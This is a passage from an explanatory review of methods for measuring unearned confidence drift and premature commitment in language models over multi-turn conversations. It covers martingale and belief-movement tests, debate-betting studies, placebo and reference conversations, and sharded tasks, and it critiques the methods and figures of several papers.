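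One conversation can't show that a model broke the rule, since the evidence may have favoured one side. But the rule limits how often confidence can rise sharply. A rational believer who starts at 0.4 can end at 0.95 in at most 0.4/0.95 = 42% of conversations, and reaches that limit only if confidence falls to zero in all the others. A model that went from 0.4 to 0.95 in 80 of 100 conversations like the bakery owner's would fail the test.

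This test assumes that the starting confidence is calibrated. In Tran's experiment, the model's stated confidence was far too low from the start. Good evidence should raise such a model's confidence, and an outsider who knew it was underconfident could predict the rise. So a violation means that either the starting confidence or the later updating was wrong, and this test alone can't show which.

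The rule also applies when no evidence arrives. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) defines the martingale property for a model that sees only the question and its own earlier answers. The bakery conversation was close to this case after the first message.

### How far confidence should move

The rule about averages has a less obvious consequence, which Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turned into a second test. They measure *movement* as the squared change in belief, added up over all the steps, and *uncertainty* as p(1 − p), which is largest at 0.5 and zero at complete certainty. For a rational believer, the two must match on average:

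expected (pₜ₊₁ − pₜ)² = expected [pₜ(1 − pₜ) − pₜ₊₁(1 − pₜ₊₁)]

In the example with two hypotheses, belief in A moves up or down by 0.3, so movement is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Uncertainty also falls by 0.09, from 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.

We can prove this by subtracting the right side from the left, which leaves (2pₜ − 1)(pₜ − pₜ₊₁). The first factor is known at turn *t*, and the second averages zero by the martingale property, so the product also averages zero.

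Too much movement means that a believer keeps changing their mind without learning much, while too little means that they became certain too easily, as the bakery model did. If its confidence in the price rise went from 0.40 to 0.55, 0.70, 0.85 and then 0.95, the movement is 0.0775, while uncertainty fell by 0.1925, about two and a half times as much.

A steady climb in confidence can be rational in a single case. Augenblick and Rabin describe a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe. Each day without one makes his victory slightly more likely, so if he never makes one, a sensible observer's belief rises to certainty in tiny steps. Campaigns in which he does make a gaffe, and belief collapses in a day, balance these slow climbs. Similarly, if a model is updating rationally, confidence that climbs smoothly in some conversations should collapse in others, and a researcher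 has to look at many conversations to see whether it does. As a rule of thumb, Augenblick and Rabin recommend a total movement of at least 3 before relying on the usual significance test. That would take about 39 conversations like the bakery's.

People seem to err in the other direction. In data from more than three thousand forecasters predicting nearly 300 geopolitical events, movement exceeded the reduction in uncertainty by 20%. On a large sports betting exchange, the two were close to equal after the researchers removed rapid price changes that looked like trading noise.

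The movement test can't detect drift in a step that starts at 0.5, because the factor 2pₜ − 1 is zero there. A model that always went from 0.5 to 0.75 would pass, even though it breaks the rule about averages. It makes sense to run both tests, especially since they use the same readings.

### The Martingale Score

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, applied the first rule to language models. They recorded a belief before and after each step of reasoning on many questions, then fitted a straight line:

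change in belief = M × starting belief + constant + error

The slope M is the Martingale Score, and it should be zero for a rational reasoner. A positive score means that claims that start high tend to gain on claims that start low, which the paper calls *belief entrenchment*. With an M of 0.10, a claim that starts at 0.8 gains 0.06 on a claim that starts at 0.2 in one step.

The main experiments covered six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The questions covered forecasts from the sites Metaculus and Polymarket, opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and whether a conference should accept a paper. Each model either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of itself, with no special instructions, instructions to question its prior opinion, or instructions to argue only for what it already believed.

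With step-by-step reasoning, the score was positive in 51 of 54 settings. It averaged 0.037 on forecasts and 0.103 on r/ChangeMyView. The prompt to think critically made little difference overall. For the conference decisions, the paper reports an average of 0.086, but the scores in its table average to that only if three negative scores are counted as positive. With the minus signs kept, the average is 0.057. All three negative scores came from the prompt to argue only for the existing belief, which should have produced the most entrenchment.

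The debates were less clear. On forecasting questions, 12 of the 18 debate scores were negative and none differed significantly from zero.

On forecasts, higher Martingale Scores go with less accurate answers. He et al. compared the score with the Brier score. When models reasoned step by step, settings with a Martingale Score near zero did slightly better than a constant answer of 0.5 would, and settings near 0.04 did worse. The paper is inconsistent about whether the relationship also holds for the conference decisions. A figure caption reports it in every set-up, but the limitations section says the study did not demonstrate it for those decisions.

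Each point in that comparison covers one model, with one prompt and one way of reasoning, on more than a hundred questions. Some of those prompts instructed the model to ignore the other side, which could raise the score and hurt accuracy for different reasons. The score is useful as a warning about a model or a prompt, but not for identifying which conversations went wrong.

I have more doubts about how the study measured beliefs. A second model, usually GPT-4o, read the reasoning and assigned a probability after every step, under instructions to give its own assessment "as an independent third-party observer". The score may therefore partly measure how far a one-sided argument sways GPT-4o. Other model judges agreed with it fairly well (correlations of 0.75 to 0.78), as did two people who each rated about 20 problems (0.88 and 0.72), but the same argument could sway all of them. A drift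 study can avoid this by reading confidence from the model under test.

The score also leaves out the constant in the equation. If confidence in every claim rose by 0.1 at every step, wherever it started, M would be zero and the whole rise would be in the constant. A study of overconfidence should report both M and the constant.

### Noisy readings and new data

Random error in confidence readings distorts both tests. If one reading happens to be 0.05 too high, the next will probably be lower, so the belief seems to have moved and then reversed. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) show in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* that this error pushes the Martingale Score below zero and inflates measured movement, even for a perfect reasoner. When they simulated such a reasoner with about as much noise as their real readings had, it scored −0.035.

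Their correction for the score uses the reading from one turn earlier as a stand-in for the starting belief:

corrected M = Cov(pₜ₊₁ − pₜ, pₜ₋₁) / Cov(pₜ, pₜ₋₁)

Cov is the covariance, a measure of how much two quantities vary together. The error in the earlier reading doesn't affect the change from turn *t* to turn *t* + 1, so it can't create a false reversal. For the simulated reasoner, the corrected score was 0.002, indistinguishable from zero. The correction works only if the errors at different turns are independent. A judge that always mistakes a confident tone for a confident belief would still distort the result. Simple random noise would have made He and colleagues' scores too low, so it can't explain why they were positive.

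Akke and colleagues then ran both corrected tests on five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models chose batches of chemistry and biology experiments over ten rounds. After each round, they received the results, which the researchers looked up in existing datasets. A judge model used each model's reasoning to estimate the likelihood it assigned to each ingredient or setting being part of the best combination.

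The models overreacted to new data. At every step, their scores were negative and their beliefs moved too much, whether or not the prompt revealed what the experiments were about. The first update was about three times as large as the later ones. Overreaction is the opposite of entrenchment, and I suspect the task explains much of the difference, because these models received new results every round while those in the 2025 study reasoned without any new evidence.

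The bakery conversation is more like the first case, but many real conversations mix the two. Entrenchment in turns without new information could then cancel out overreaction in turns with new information, and the pooled score would look fine. A researcher should compute the score separately for each kind of turn.

Model size may also matter. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) showed seven open models a series of coin flips, one per turn, and asked them to predict the next. If every bias of the coin is equally likely at the start, the justified probability of heads on the next flip after *h* heads in *t* flips is (h + 1)/(t + 2), so seven heads in ten flips should give 0.67. The smaller models often stayed too close to 0.5, while the larger ones frequently went too far towards 0 or 1. The larger models had up to 70 billion parameters, and all seven belong to the older Llama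 3 and Qwen 2.5 families.

### Debates in which both sides expect to win

Debates are another test that needs no answer key, because only one side can win. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen had ten models debate six policy motions, such as whether the G20 countries should join a single carbon market. Each debate had an opening, a rebuttal and a final speech. After each speech, the debater bet between 0 and 100 on its own victory and privately wrote its reasons.

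Each of the four set-ups had 60 debates. In the first, different models faced each other. In the other three, each model debated a copy of itself and knew that its opponent was equally capable. In one of these three, the models were also told that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, and in another, the bets were public. Each average below covers 120 bets.

| Set-up | After opening | After rebuttal | After final speech |
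|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% |
| Copy of itself | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% |
| Copy, told the odds are 50% | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% |
| Copy, bets public | 63.5% | 69.4% | 74.2% |

In 61.7% of the debates between different models, both sides finished more than 75% confident of winning. The paper goes too far in calling this mathematically impossible, because each debater places its bet after reading its own latest speech but not its opponent's. Suppose every speech is equally likely to be strong or weak, a strong speech always beats a weak one, and a coin toss settles ties. A debater who has just written a strong speech then has a 75% chance of winning. In a quarter of debates, both speeches are strong, and both sides can rationally put their chances of winning at 75%.

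But in another quarter of cases both speeches are weak, and both sides should put their chance of winning at 25%. Bets should average 50% overall because exactly half of all debaters win. This holds after every round, whatever each side has read, and even if the judge favours one side. In self-debates it holds for each model separately, since the same model argues both sides. The results include the pairs of high bets but not the pairs of low ones. When models debated copies of themselves without being told the odds, both sides finished above 75% in 35% of private-bet debates, and in none did both finish at 50% or below. In debates between different models, all 120 final bets were above 50%.

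So the objection explains how some debates can end with two confident sides, but not the averages or their rise. The test also doesn't depend on who won, which is useful because a jury of six AI judges agreed unanimously on only 38% of the debates between different models.

The rise from 50.0% to 57.1% seems easier to interpret than the other results because the models had just read the correct answer, but two models account for half of it. Gemini 2.0 Flash started at 36% and Qwen-Max at 43%, both too low, so part of their movement was a correction. The other eight rose from 52.6% to 56.9% on average, and two of them, o3-mini and QwQ-32B, finished exactly where they started, at or very near 50%. Nothing in a symmetrical debate can justify the remaining rise, but it is smaller than the headline figure and not universal. The movement test would barely detect it, because most of these bets started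 close to 0.5.

A bet also isn't quite a probability, because the rules in the appendix don't reward a debater for betting its true chance of winning. Winners collect their opponent's stake and losers forfeit their own. One model wrote that it would bet the maximum because its copy would surely do the same. A separate model compared the bets with the private reasoning and judged 11.6% of them too high in ordinary self-debates, but only 3.1% in debates between different models, where the bets were highest. Bluffing therefore probably explains little of the main result, though it may matter more when bets are public. The paper's tables list the models in the public set-up as not knowing the odds, but the prompt in its appendix includes them. If the prompt is accurate, making the bets public was enough to raise the average opening bet from 50.0% to 63.5%.

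Prompting reduced the drift in confidence but not the initial overconfidence. When Prasad and Nguyen asked the models to think through why their opponent might win, confidence in self-debates rose by 3 points, from 67.0% to 70.1%, compared with 11 points without the request.

All ten models date from 2024 and 2025, and the bets were on who would win the debate, not on which side was true. A debater has to defend its assigned side and may expect to persuade a judge of something it considers false. A model advising a bakery owner is in a different situation, because she wants to know what happened to her customers.

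Later debate studies are similar to this experiment but don't repeat it. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two models debated questions about cause and effect, and their confidence in the answer they finally agreed on rose drastically. Confidence in a winning answer can rise for good reasons, as in the example with two hypotheses. In 577 cases, the debate corrected a first speaker who had begun with a wrong answer at more than 90% confidence. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) reports that confidence in the second round had a correlation of 0.69 with confidence in the first and only 0.10 with being right. This shows that confidence persists through a debate largely regardless of accuracy, but not that it rises. Whether current models still become more confident of winning as they debate is an open question. The original experiment, which could be repeated on current models to test this, cost about $13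 to run.

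## How do reference conversations show that a rise in confidence was not earned?

The martingale and movement tests can show that a model's confidence changes in ways that a rational believer's would not, but they don't identify the cause. To find the cause, researchers use a *reference conversation* that differs from the tested one in only one respect. If confidence rises in only one of the conversations, that difference is responsible.

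### One subtraction

Suppose a model answers a set of questions, and the user then asks for more detail four times. The model's average confidence in its original answers rises from 0.70 to 0.85. In the reference conversations, the user makes small talk for four turns instead, and confidence in the same answers rises from 0.70 to 0.74.

unexplained rise = (0.85 − 0.70) − (0.74 − 0.70) = 0.11

Four turns of small talk alone raise confidence by 0.04. The remaining 0.11 comes from the requests for detail and the model's replies to them.

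The subtraction identifies a cause of the rise in confidence, but we need to check accuracy to tell whether the rise was earned. The model's first answers don't change during the conversation, so neither does the share that is correct. If that share is 70%, the model started out calibrated and the whole rise of 0.15 is unearned, including the 0.04 that small talk also produced. If it is 85%, the model was underconfident at first and the conversation happened to correct it.

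The 0.04 means something different when the reference conversation contains real evidence. If the user supplies four clues one at a time in the original conversation and all four in a single message in the reference, confidence should rise in both. The 0.04 is then the rise when the model gets the clues together, and the 0.11 is the effect of spreading them over several turns.

Researchers have used these kinds of reference:

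| Reference | What differs from the tested conversation | What a gap in confidence points to |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo turns | The turns contain nothing relevant | The content of the turns, as opposed to their number |
| Neutral requests to elaborate | The user adds no facts | New facts from the user, as opposed to the model's own added text |
| The same question in fresh conversations | There is no history | The history as a whole, once random variation is known |
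| All the information in one prompt | There are no separate turns | Getting the facts bit by bit |
| Earlier answer hidden, or credited to someone else | The model can't see its answer, or doesn't take it for its own | The pull of its own answer |
| Earlier turns by another model | The earlier replies have other wording and content | Those replies |
| A conversation or reply by an expert | Someone competent does the model's job | Departure from good practice |

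(Putting the question last helps to measure whether a model answers too soon, and judging a claim outside its conversation helps when user and model strengthen each other's beliefs.)

For the subtraction to work, the researcher has to hold everything else constant:

- the model version, its settings and any hidden instructions
- the facts the model has, and their order
- the claim whose confidence is read
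- the readout, including its wording and whose message the answer appears in
- the number of turns and the amount of text, unless length is the thing under test
- the user's tone, and any instruction about how to use the history

Stated confidence can depend on whose message contains the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found this effect in open models, and it also appeared in GPT-5.2, whose stated confidence was 0.11 higher when the answer was in its own message. That difference alone could produce the entire unexplained rise in the example.

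Starting confidence should also match, because confidence that begins at 0.98 has almost no room to rise. The comparison needs many matched pairs, since two runs of the same conversation are rarely identical.

### What an empty turn does

A *placebo turn* lengthens the conversation but adds no relevant information. In their guessing games, Caiqi Zhang and colleagues continued a game from the same point in two ways, once with the real next clue and once with the question "Is this a valid hint?" and the answer "Yes." The models then guessed again and rated their guesses. The table shows average confidence in the city games for two of the five readouts.

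| Model | P(True) before | After empty turn | After real clue | P(Sufficient) before | After empty turn | After real clue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Llama 70B | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.28 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.52 |

In Qwen 72B, an empty turn raised P(True) by 14.6 points and a real clue raised it by 29.3, so about half of the rise after a real clue did not come from the clue's content. In Llama 8B, the empty turn raised confidence slightly more than the real clue did.

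Longer conversations don't always make models more confident. P(True) didn't change in Llama 70B, fell slightly in Qwen 7B, and fell by an average of 3.9 points in the games about objects. Across all models, readouts and games, empty turns significantly raised or lowered confidence in 18 of 40 comparisons, while real clues changed it significantly in 27.

P(Sufficient) mostly fell after an empty turn, most strikingly in Llama 70B, from 14.3% to 3.0%. The paper counts this as a strength because the readout penalises useless turns. But an empty turn removes none of the earlier clues, so by the paper's own standard, that a placebo should change almost nothing, a fall is also an error. A fall is safer than a rise if the aim is to avoid overconfidence, but in a drift study it could make the next real clue look more informative than it was.

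The table's figure of 0.52 for Qwen 72B's P(Sufficient) after a real clue is probably an error. It would mean a drop from 0.65, but the same readout rose steadily in the same games, with a τ of 0.84. The unrounded figure, 51.98%, is also exactly that model's starting value for P(True).

The placebo, "Yes", may itself have raised P(True). In a guessing game it can sound like approval, and the model then had to choose between "True" and "False". The experiment is worth repeating with several placebos, including some that don't express agreement.

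### Choosing the filler

Irrelevant text can also change a model's accuracy. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Prior Context* (2025) found that accuracy fell in all six models tested when unrelated chat came before a question. GPT-4o lost 12% of its accuracy with about 4,000 tokens of chat. A placebo that lowers accuracy but leaves confidence unchanged makes the model overconfident, so a study should also record accuracy in the reference conversations.

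Other results are milder. Gorle, Yadav and Weissman, in *Quantifying Information Gain and Redundancy in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, measured, in bits, how much new information each reply contained. Unrelated earlier questions did not reduce that amount compared with no history.

The kind of filler seems to explain some of the disagreement. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) padded prompts with blank space, chosen as the least distracting filler, and concluded that length itself does harm. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, disputes this for tasks that involve finding a fact in a long text. With about 32,000 tokens of readable but neutral filler, Qwen2.5 1.5B still found the right number at least 96% of the time. When Liu hid the same filler from the model but kept the gap it occupied, accuracy fell to around 50%. On exam questions,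 4,096 tokens of blank space cut the model's accuracy from 59.1% to 36.0%, while readable text cut it to 57.5%.

In Liu's retrieval task, statements that gave a rival answer to the same question reduced accuracy the most. Across five models, accuracy was at least 97% without such a statement and between 25% and 52% with one or more. Liu tested small models and measured accuracy, not confidence, but the result still offers practical guidance for writing a placebo turn, which should consist of ordinary, readable text that mentions none of the candidate answers. In the bakery conversation, for example, the owner could chat about the weather but not about the competitor's croissants.

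### The same facts in one prompt

Caiqi Zhang's team also replaced the turns of each game with a short summary of the clues so far. Accuracy differed by less than one point on average, but confidence often changed sharply. In the object games, P(Sufficient) dropped from 0.63 to 0.13 for Qwen 7B and from 0.35 to 0.15 for Llama 70B. In the city games, Llama 8B's P(True) fell from 0.81 to 0.52, while Llama 70B's stated percentage rose from 0.81 to 0.88.

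Llama 8B was badly overconfident in both formats, as only about 15% of its city guesses were right. Its lower confidence with the summary was therefore not the correct level, and the extra 0.29 can't simply be blamed on the turns. Neither version contained the model's earlier guesses, so attachment to them can't explain the gap. Rewriting the clues was enough to produce it. A researcher who uses a single prompt as the reference should try more than one format, such as a summary and a word-for-word copy of the user's messages, and check whether the unexplained rise remains.

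Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran into the same problem with newer models in a medical study, *Context presentation and native conversation structure in large language model responses*. They wrote eight five-turn scripts in which a user's messages show a growing risk of suicide. Experts set the latest turn by which a model should direct the user to real-world help. The team tested three chatbots on each script, in three formats.

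| What the model received | Timely, appropriate help |
|---|---|
| The latest message alone | 10 of 24 (41.7%) |
| An ordinary conversation, with the model's own replies | 12 of 24 (50.0%) |
| All the user's messages so far, pasted into a fresh prompt | 21 of 24 (87.5%) |

According to the paper, this result does not justify concluding that a model's earlier replies keep it from recognizing how serious things have become, because the pasted prompt differed in other ways. It put the user's messages side by side and explicitly told the model to consider all the information provided. The pasted format also produced slightly more false alarms about users who were distressed but not suicidal, in 13 of 60 replies compared with 11 in ordinary conversation.

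The three models also behaved very differently. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.6 Sol, did better in ordinary conversation than with pasted messages by one script out of eight, while Gemini 3.5 Flash did worse by three and ByteDance's Doubao by seven. Changing one thing at a time could help show what caused the gap, for instance adding the same instruction to the ordinary conversation, or pasting in the model's replies along with the user's messages.

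### Asking only for elaboration

The bakery owner gave her facts at the start and then only made requests. Harshavardhan's experiment tested almost exactly this situation, using neutral requests such as "Can you elaborate on that in more detail?" and fresh repeats of the opening question. It also had a baseline condition in which the model answered each question once.

Subtracting the fresh repeats from the conversations with elaboration gives the following changes between the first and fifth readings:

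| Model | With elaboration | Fresh repeats | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.032 | −0.004 | −0.028 |
| GPT-5.2 | +0.007 | −0.006 | +0.013 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.001 | +0.002 | −0.001 |

Nearly all the change in confidence came from open-ended questions, where it fell by 0.094 for Claude and rose by 0.026 for GPT-5.2. Confidence on factual questions didn't change at all, but this isn't very reassuring because the models were already 98 to 100% confident and could hardly go higher.

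Harshavardhan prepared 150 questions but, to save money, used only five of each type per model in the elaboration condition, so Claude's fall of 0.094 is an average over five questions.

It is also unclear how the confidence readings could show a change from the first turn to the fifth. That takes two readings, but according to the paper, they come from the prompt "What are you most and least confident about in your answer?", which appeared only once in each conversation, at a random position. The prompt also isn't neutral, because answering it involves looking for weak points, and that alone might explain why Claude became less sure.

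The calibration results are less reliable. The paper describes its open-ended questions as having no single correct answer, yet it scores the replies as right or wrong, and it reports near-zero accuracy on them for Claude. If a model is almost certain of all 15 answers and only the five open-ended ones count as wrong, its ECE is 5/15, or 0.33. All three models start between 0.33 and 0.36, so the starting error is probably due to the scoring rule rather than the models' calibration.

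In the fresh repeats, Gemini's ECE falls from 0.327 in the first conversation to 0.005 in the second, and stays there. Claude's falls from 0.292 to 0.055 and GPT-5.2's from 0.354 to 0.123. Harshavardhan interprets this as a natural improvement with repeated exposure, which elaboration then suppresses. But nothing carries over between these independent conversations, so repeated exposure can't improve calibration, and their order should make no difference on average. Something in the scoring must have treated the first repeat differently.

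The elaboration condition shows a similar oddity. Gemini's ECE over the five turns is 0.33, 0.20, 0.33, 0.07 and 0.33, and the other two models also score high on odd turns and low on even ones. It is hard to see why a model's attachment to its own words would alternate from turn to turn. The reported jump in GPT-5.2's ECE to 0.63 at the fifth turn is equally doubtful. The changes in confidence don't depend on how the answers were scored, so they may still hold.

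Even with these faults repaired, the design would not show whether a model anchors on its own words, because a conversation with four requests differs from a fresh one in its length, the user's requests and the model's replies. To test for anchoring, a researcher has to change the model's replies and keep everything else the same.

### Hiding the model's own answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, did this with a simple conversation. They asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, then asked for a final answer. In one version the model could see its first answer, and in the other the letters "xx" replaced it. Some conversations also included advice from a supposed second model. The conversations without advice are the most useful for measuring drift, because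 their second prompt held no new information about the city.

The team measured confidence from token probabilities, adjusted to match accuracy on a large set of similar questions. When the first answer was hidden, the model's final confidence in it exceeded the justified level by only 0.001. When the answer was visible, the excess was 0.210, and the model never changed its answer. Visibility was the only difference between the two conditions, so the 0.209 gap is one of the clearest examples in the literature of an unearned rise in confidence.

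Kumaran's team also used the subtraction to measure the model's overreaction to contrary advice. The advice lowered the model's confidence too much, but a visible first answer raised it, so the two errors partly cancelled and the model looked more sensible than it was. After removing the average boost from seeing the answer, the team found that contrary advice moved the model's confidence twice as far as it should have.

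They also tested other explanations for the model's stubbornness. To see whether it simply copies any answer it sees, they showed it wrong answers to a trivial question about which of two numbers is even, and it corrected them most of the time. They also tested whether text in the prompt outweighs facts the model has to recall from training, by using invented cities whose latitudes were all listed in the prompt. The effect persisted.

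Telling the model that the visible answer came from a *different* model did remove the effect. The model then changed answers about equally often whether that answer was visible (33.2%) or hidden (31.3%). This test measured how often the model changed answers, not its confidence, but the result is consistent with the gap that Sanz-Guerrero's team found between a model's own answers and a user's.

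A model's own words can also make it more likely to change its answer. *Who Flips?* (2026) gave seven models an argument against their answer, either anonymously or described as something they had produced in an earlier session. Every model switched more often when told the argument was its own, by 7.1 percentage points on average. So models give more weight to statements they appear to have written, which can raise or lower their confidence depending on what the statements support.

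### Replacing the earlier replies

A single "xx" won't stand in for the long replies in real conversations. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) edited the histories of real conversations between people and chatbots. They replaced each chatbot reply with a placeholder or a one-sentence summary, or kept only the last exchange. According to a model judge, the summaries often worked as well as the full history.

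They also looked for replies in which GPT-5.2 carried over an error or assumption from earlier in the conversation, and their judge flagged 104 of 729. To rule out length as the cause, they took the 96 flagged cases in the three most common categories and replaced the earlier replies with equally long passages from Wikipedia or unrelated code. They then generated new responses, and the judge flagged none of these.

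This evidence is weaker than it seems. The team reran only the cases that had already failed, and some of those would probably have passed on a second try with the original history. Removing the earlier replies also removes any earlier error that could carry over, so a score of zero is close to guaranteed. A fair test would rerun the unflagged cases too, and generate new responses from both versions of the history.

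An encyclopedia passage also isn't neutral when it appears as the model's own reply. In one case GPT-5.2 apologised that "something clearly went wrong in my earlier replies". A model may well lower its confidence just because its earlier replies look like nonsense. Plausible replies that don't bear on the question would make better filler.

A more natural replacement is a history written by another model. Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, had one model write all the replies except the last, and a second model write the last one. They compared each result with a conversation on the same material that the second model had written from the start:

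effect of the switch = score(A, then B) − score(B throughout)

There are 72 ways to switch from one of nine models to another. The team tried each on 200 conversations about a text passage and 200 in which the user kept adding instructions. Sixteen switches had a statistically significant effect on the first task and 18 on the second, while chance alone would produce about four on each. Some switches made results worse, but others improved them considerably. GPT-5 nano followed all the instructions 13 percentage points more often when Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written the earlier replies.

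In the conversations about a passage, the text remained available to the end, so the last model could have checked every earlier answer against it, but the scores still changed. DeepSeek-V3.2 lost 4.5 points when it took over from GPT-5 nano, which suggests that it built on the earlier answers without rereading the passage. The bakery model did something similar when it built on "the likely main cause" and no longer considered the owner's first message.

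Khraishi's team measured task scores, but the same subtraction works with confidence at the last turn. The result needs careful interpretation because two models' replies differ in substance as well as style, and a switch can help simply because the first model got more answers right. The last model also receives the borrowed replies as though they were its own, so this design tests the effect of what the replies contain, not who wrote them. Testing the effect of authorship requires keeping the text the same while changing its label, as Kumaran's team did in its experiments.

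A researcher can also leave the replies unchanged and vary how many the model sees. *DelusionEval* (2026) adds different numbers of earlier messages from the same conversation, using only cases where that many exist so that short histories aren't counted as long ones. It then separates the length of the history from how often the model's earlier replies already showed the behaviour in question, since the two usually increase together.

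### References written by experts

All these designs compare a model with itself or with another model. If the model is overconfident from the first turn, or if every model shares the fault, the measured difference can be zero. Dongre and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B turn by turn with GPT-4.1 as the user's requests increasingly conflicted with a set of fixed rules. GPT-4.1 is a good standard there because anyone can check that it kept to a rule such as the word limit. An explanation of why a bakery lost its customers can't be checked as easily, and a stronger model's explanation might also be wrong, only more fluent.

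Experts can set an outside standard by writing down in advance what a good conversation should do. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026), which studies assistants for older adults, compares each of the assistant's turns with a written plan for the session and labels the departures, including premature closure. Those labels were less reliable than the study's measures of whether the assistant had covered the planned content. A plan also works best for sessions with a set agenda, which most chatbot conversations lack.

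Another way is to have experts answer in the model's place. *Bridging the English-Arabic Medical Knowledge Gap* (2026) used 100 patient conversations of three to eight turns, each stopping just before the final reply. Two clinicians independently wrote their best reply to each. Having two replies helps in judging closure because differences between them show how much the evidence leaves open. A model that names a single diagnosis has probably closed too soon if both clinicians list three, but that is less clear if one of them also names only one.

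The clinicians answered only at the end, so their answers can show that a model ended up overconfident but not when that happened. To find out when, they would have to write down their own probabilities after every turn, before seeing the next one.

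## How is it measured that a model answers too soon?

Researchers can tell when a model went wrong by controlling the information it has at each turn. Replies from experts who respond only at the end of a conversation can't show this. The usual method is to take a complete problem with a known answer, cut it into pieces and reveal one piece per turn. The turn at which the model first gives a definite answer is its *first commitment*.

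The bakery owner's first message could be split up this way. She would start by asking for the main reason she has been losing customers since spring, then mention the price rise, the competitor and the roadworks in separate messages. A model that gives the price rise as the main reason at the second turn has answered before she has mentioned the other two possible causes.

Researchers can then compare three scores, which give two differences:

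cost at first commitment = accuracy with everything at once − accuracy of the first answer

lasting cost = accuracy with everything at once − accuracy of the final answer

Two measures are how much accuracy the model loses by first committing to an answer instead of waiting, and how much of that loss remains after all the facts have arrived.

### Cutting up a task

The method, called *sharding*, comes from *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) and splits a problem across several messages. In one maths problem, Jay is preparing for a snowball fight. He can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the problem asks how long he needs to reach 60. Eight melt per hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. In the sharded version, the first message asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready, and each later message adds one of the other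 facts.

GPT-4o proposed how to split about 600 instructions into pieces, and the researchers reviewed and edited the splits by hand. To check that splitting had not lost anything, they also gave models all the pieces in a single message, and the models did about 95% as well as with the original wording. When the same pieces arrived over several turns, performance fell by an average of 39% across 15 models from 2024 and 2025 and six tasks, including programming, database queries and summaries. Translation, which they tested separately, showed no such fall, because a model can translate each new sentence without redoing the earlier ones. The method needs tasks in which a late piece can change the whole answer.

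Another model plays the user and reveals at most one piece per turn. A classifier then sorts each reply into one of seven kinds:

| Kind of reply | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Answer attempt | A complete answer |
| Clarification | One short question |
| Interrogation | Several questions |
| Discussion | Talk about the problem, with no answer or question |
| Hedging | Several answers, each for a different case |
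| Refusal | A refusal with no follow-up question |
| Missing | Nothing |

Only an answer attempt counts as commitment. "Three hours if nothing melts, longer if some do" would be hedging.

In a manual check, the classifier chose the right kind of reply about 95% of the time. But finding the first attempt depends on classifying several replies correctly. If errors are independent, a conversation with six replies has a 26% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.95⁶). Not every error would change where the first attempt is found, but a study that depends on exact timing should check some conversations by hand.

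### Early attempts and final scores

Laban and Hayashi grouped conversations by how far into each one the model first attempted an answer, then averaged the final scores in each group.

| First attempt came in | Average final score |
|---|---|
| First fifth of the conversation | 30.9 |
| Second fifth | 40.5 |
| Third fifth | 51.7 |
| Fourth fifth | 60.4 |
| Last fifth | 64.4 |

These figures cover only programming and maths. On the other four tasks, models usually attempted an answer at the first turn, so the timing varied too little to study. All 15 models scored higher when they first answered in the last fifth of the conversation than in the first fifth, though not all improved steadily. For example, DeepSeek R1's score fell from 66.4 in the fourth fifth to 50.2 in the last.

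Laban and Hayashi suggest that early answers contain wrong assumptions that the model keeps even when new facts contradict them. This is plausible, but the table can't establish it, because the experiment didn't control when the models answered. Some problems may be both hard to solve and likely to get early answers, in which case the early answer didn't cause the failure. The table pools all the problems, but each model attempted every problem ten times, so comparing early and late attempts at the *same* problem would remove this explanation.

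A less obvious difficulty is that a conversation stops as soon as the model answers correctly, so how early the first attempt seems depends partly on whether it was correct. Suppose the model first answers at the third turn of a conversation planned for six. If the answer is right, the conversation ends there and the attempt counts as coming at the very end, but if it is wrong, the conversation can continue to the sixth turn and the same attempt may count as coming only halfway through.

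The paper's wording suggests that it measures progress by the number of turns each conversation actually lasted. If so, every correct first attempt falls in the last fifth, and the other four groups contain only conversations whose first attempt was wrong. Conversations that recover from a wrong answer also end sooner, so their first attempts fall into later groups. Scores would then rise across the table even if the timing of the answer had no effect.

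A later experiment avoids this problem. Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Composition, Not Conversation*, tested models on questions about images, splitting the question, the image or both into pieces. Each conversation continued until the model had received every piece, even if it had already answered correctly, and only the final answer counted. Across 11 open models, accuracy in the five groups, from earliest to latest answers, was 39%, 46%, 46%, 47% and 40%. Answering in the first fifth still had the lowest accuracy, but by only one point. Gemini 3.7 Flash, one of the two closed models, had its highest final accuracy, 86.5%, in the conversations with the earliest answers, though the other groups were within four points.

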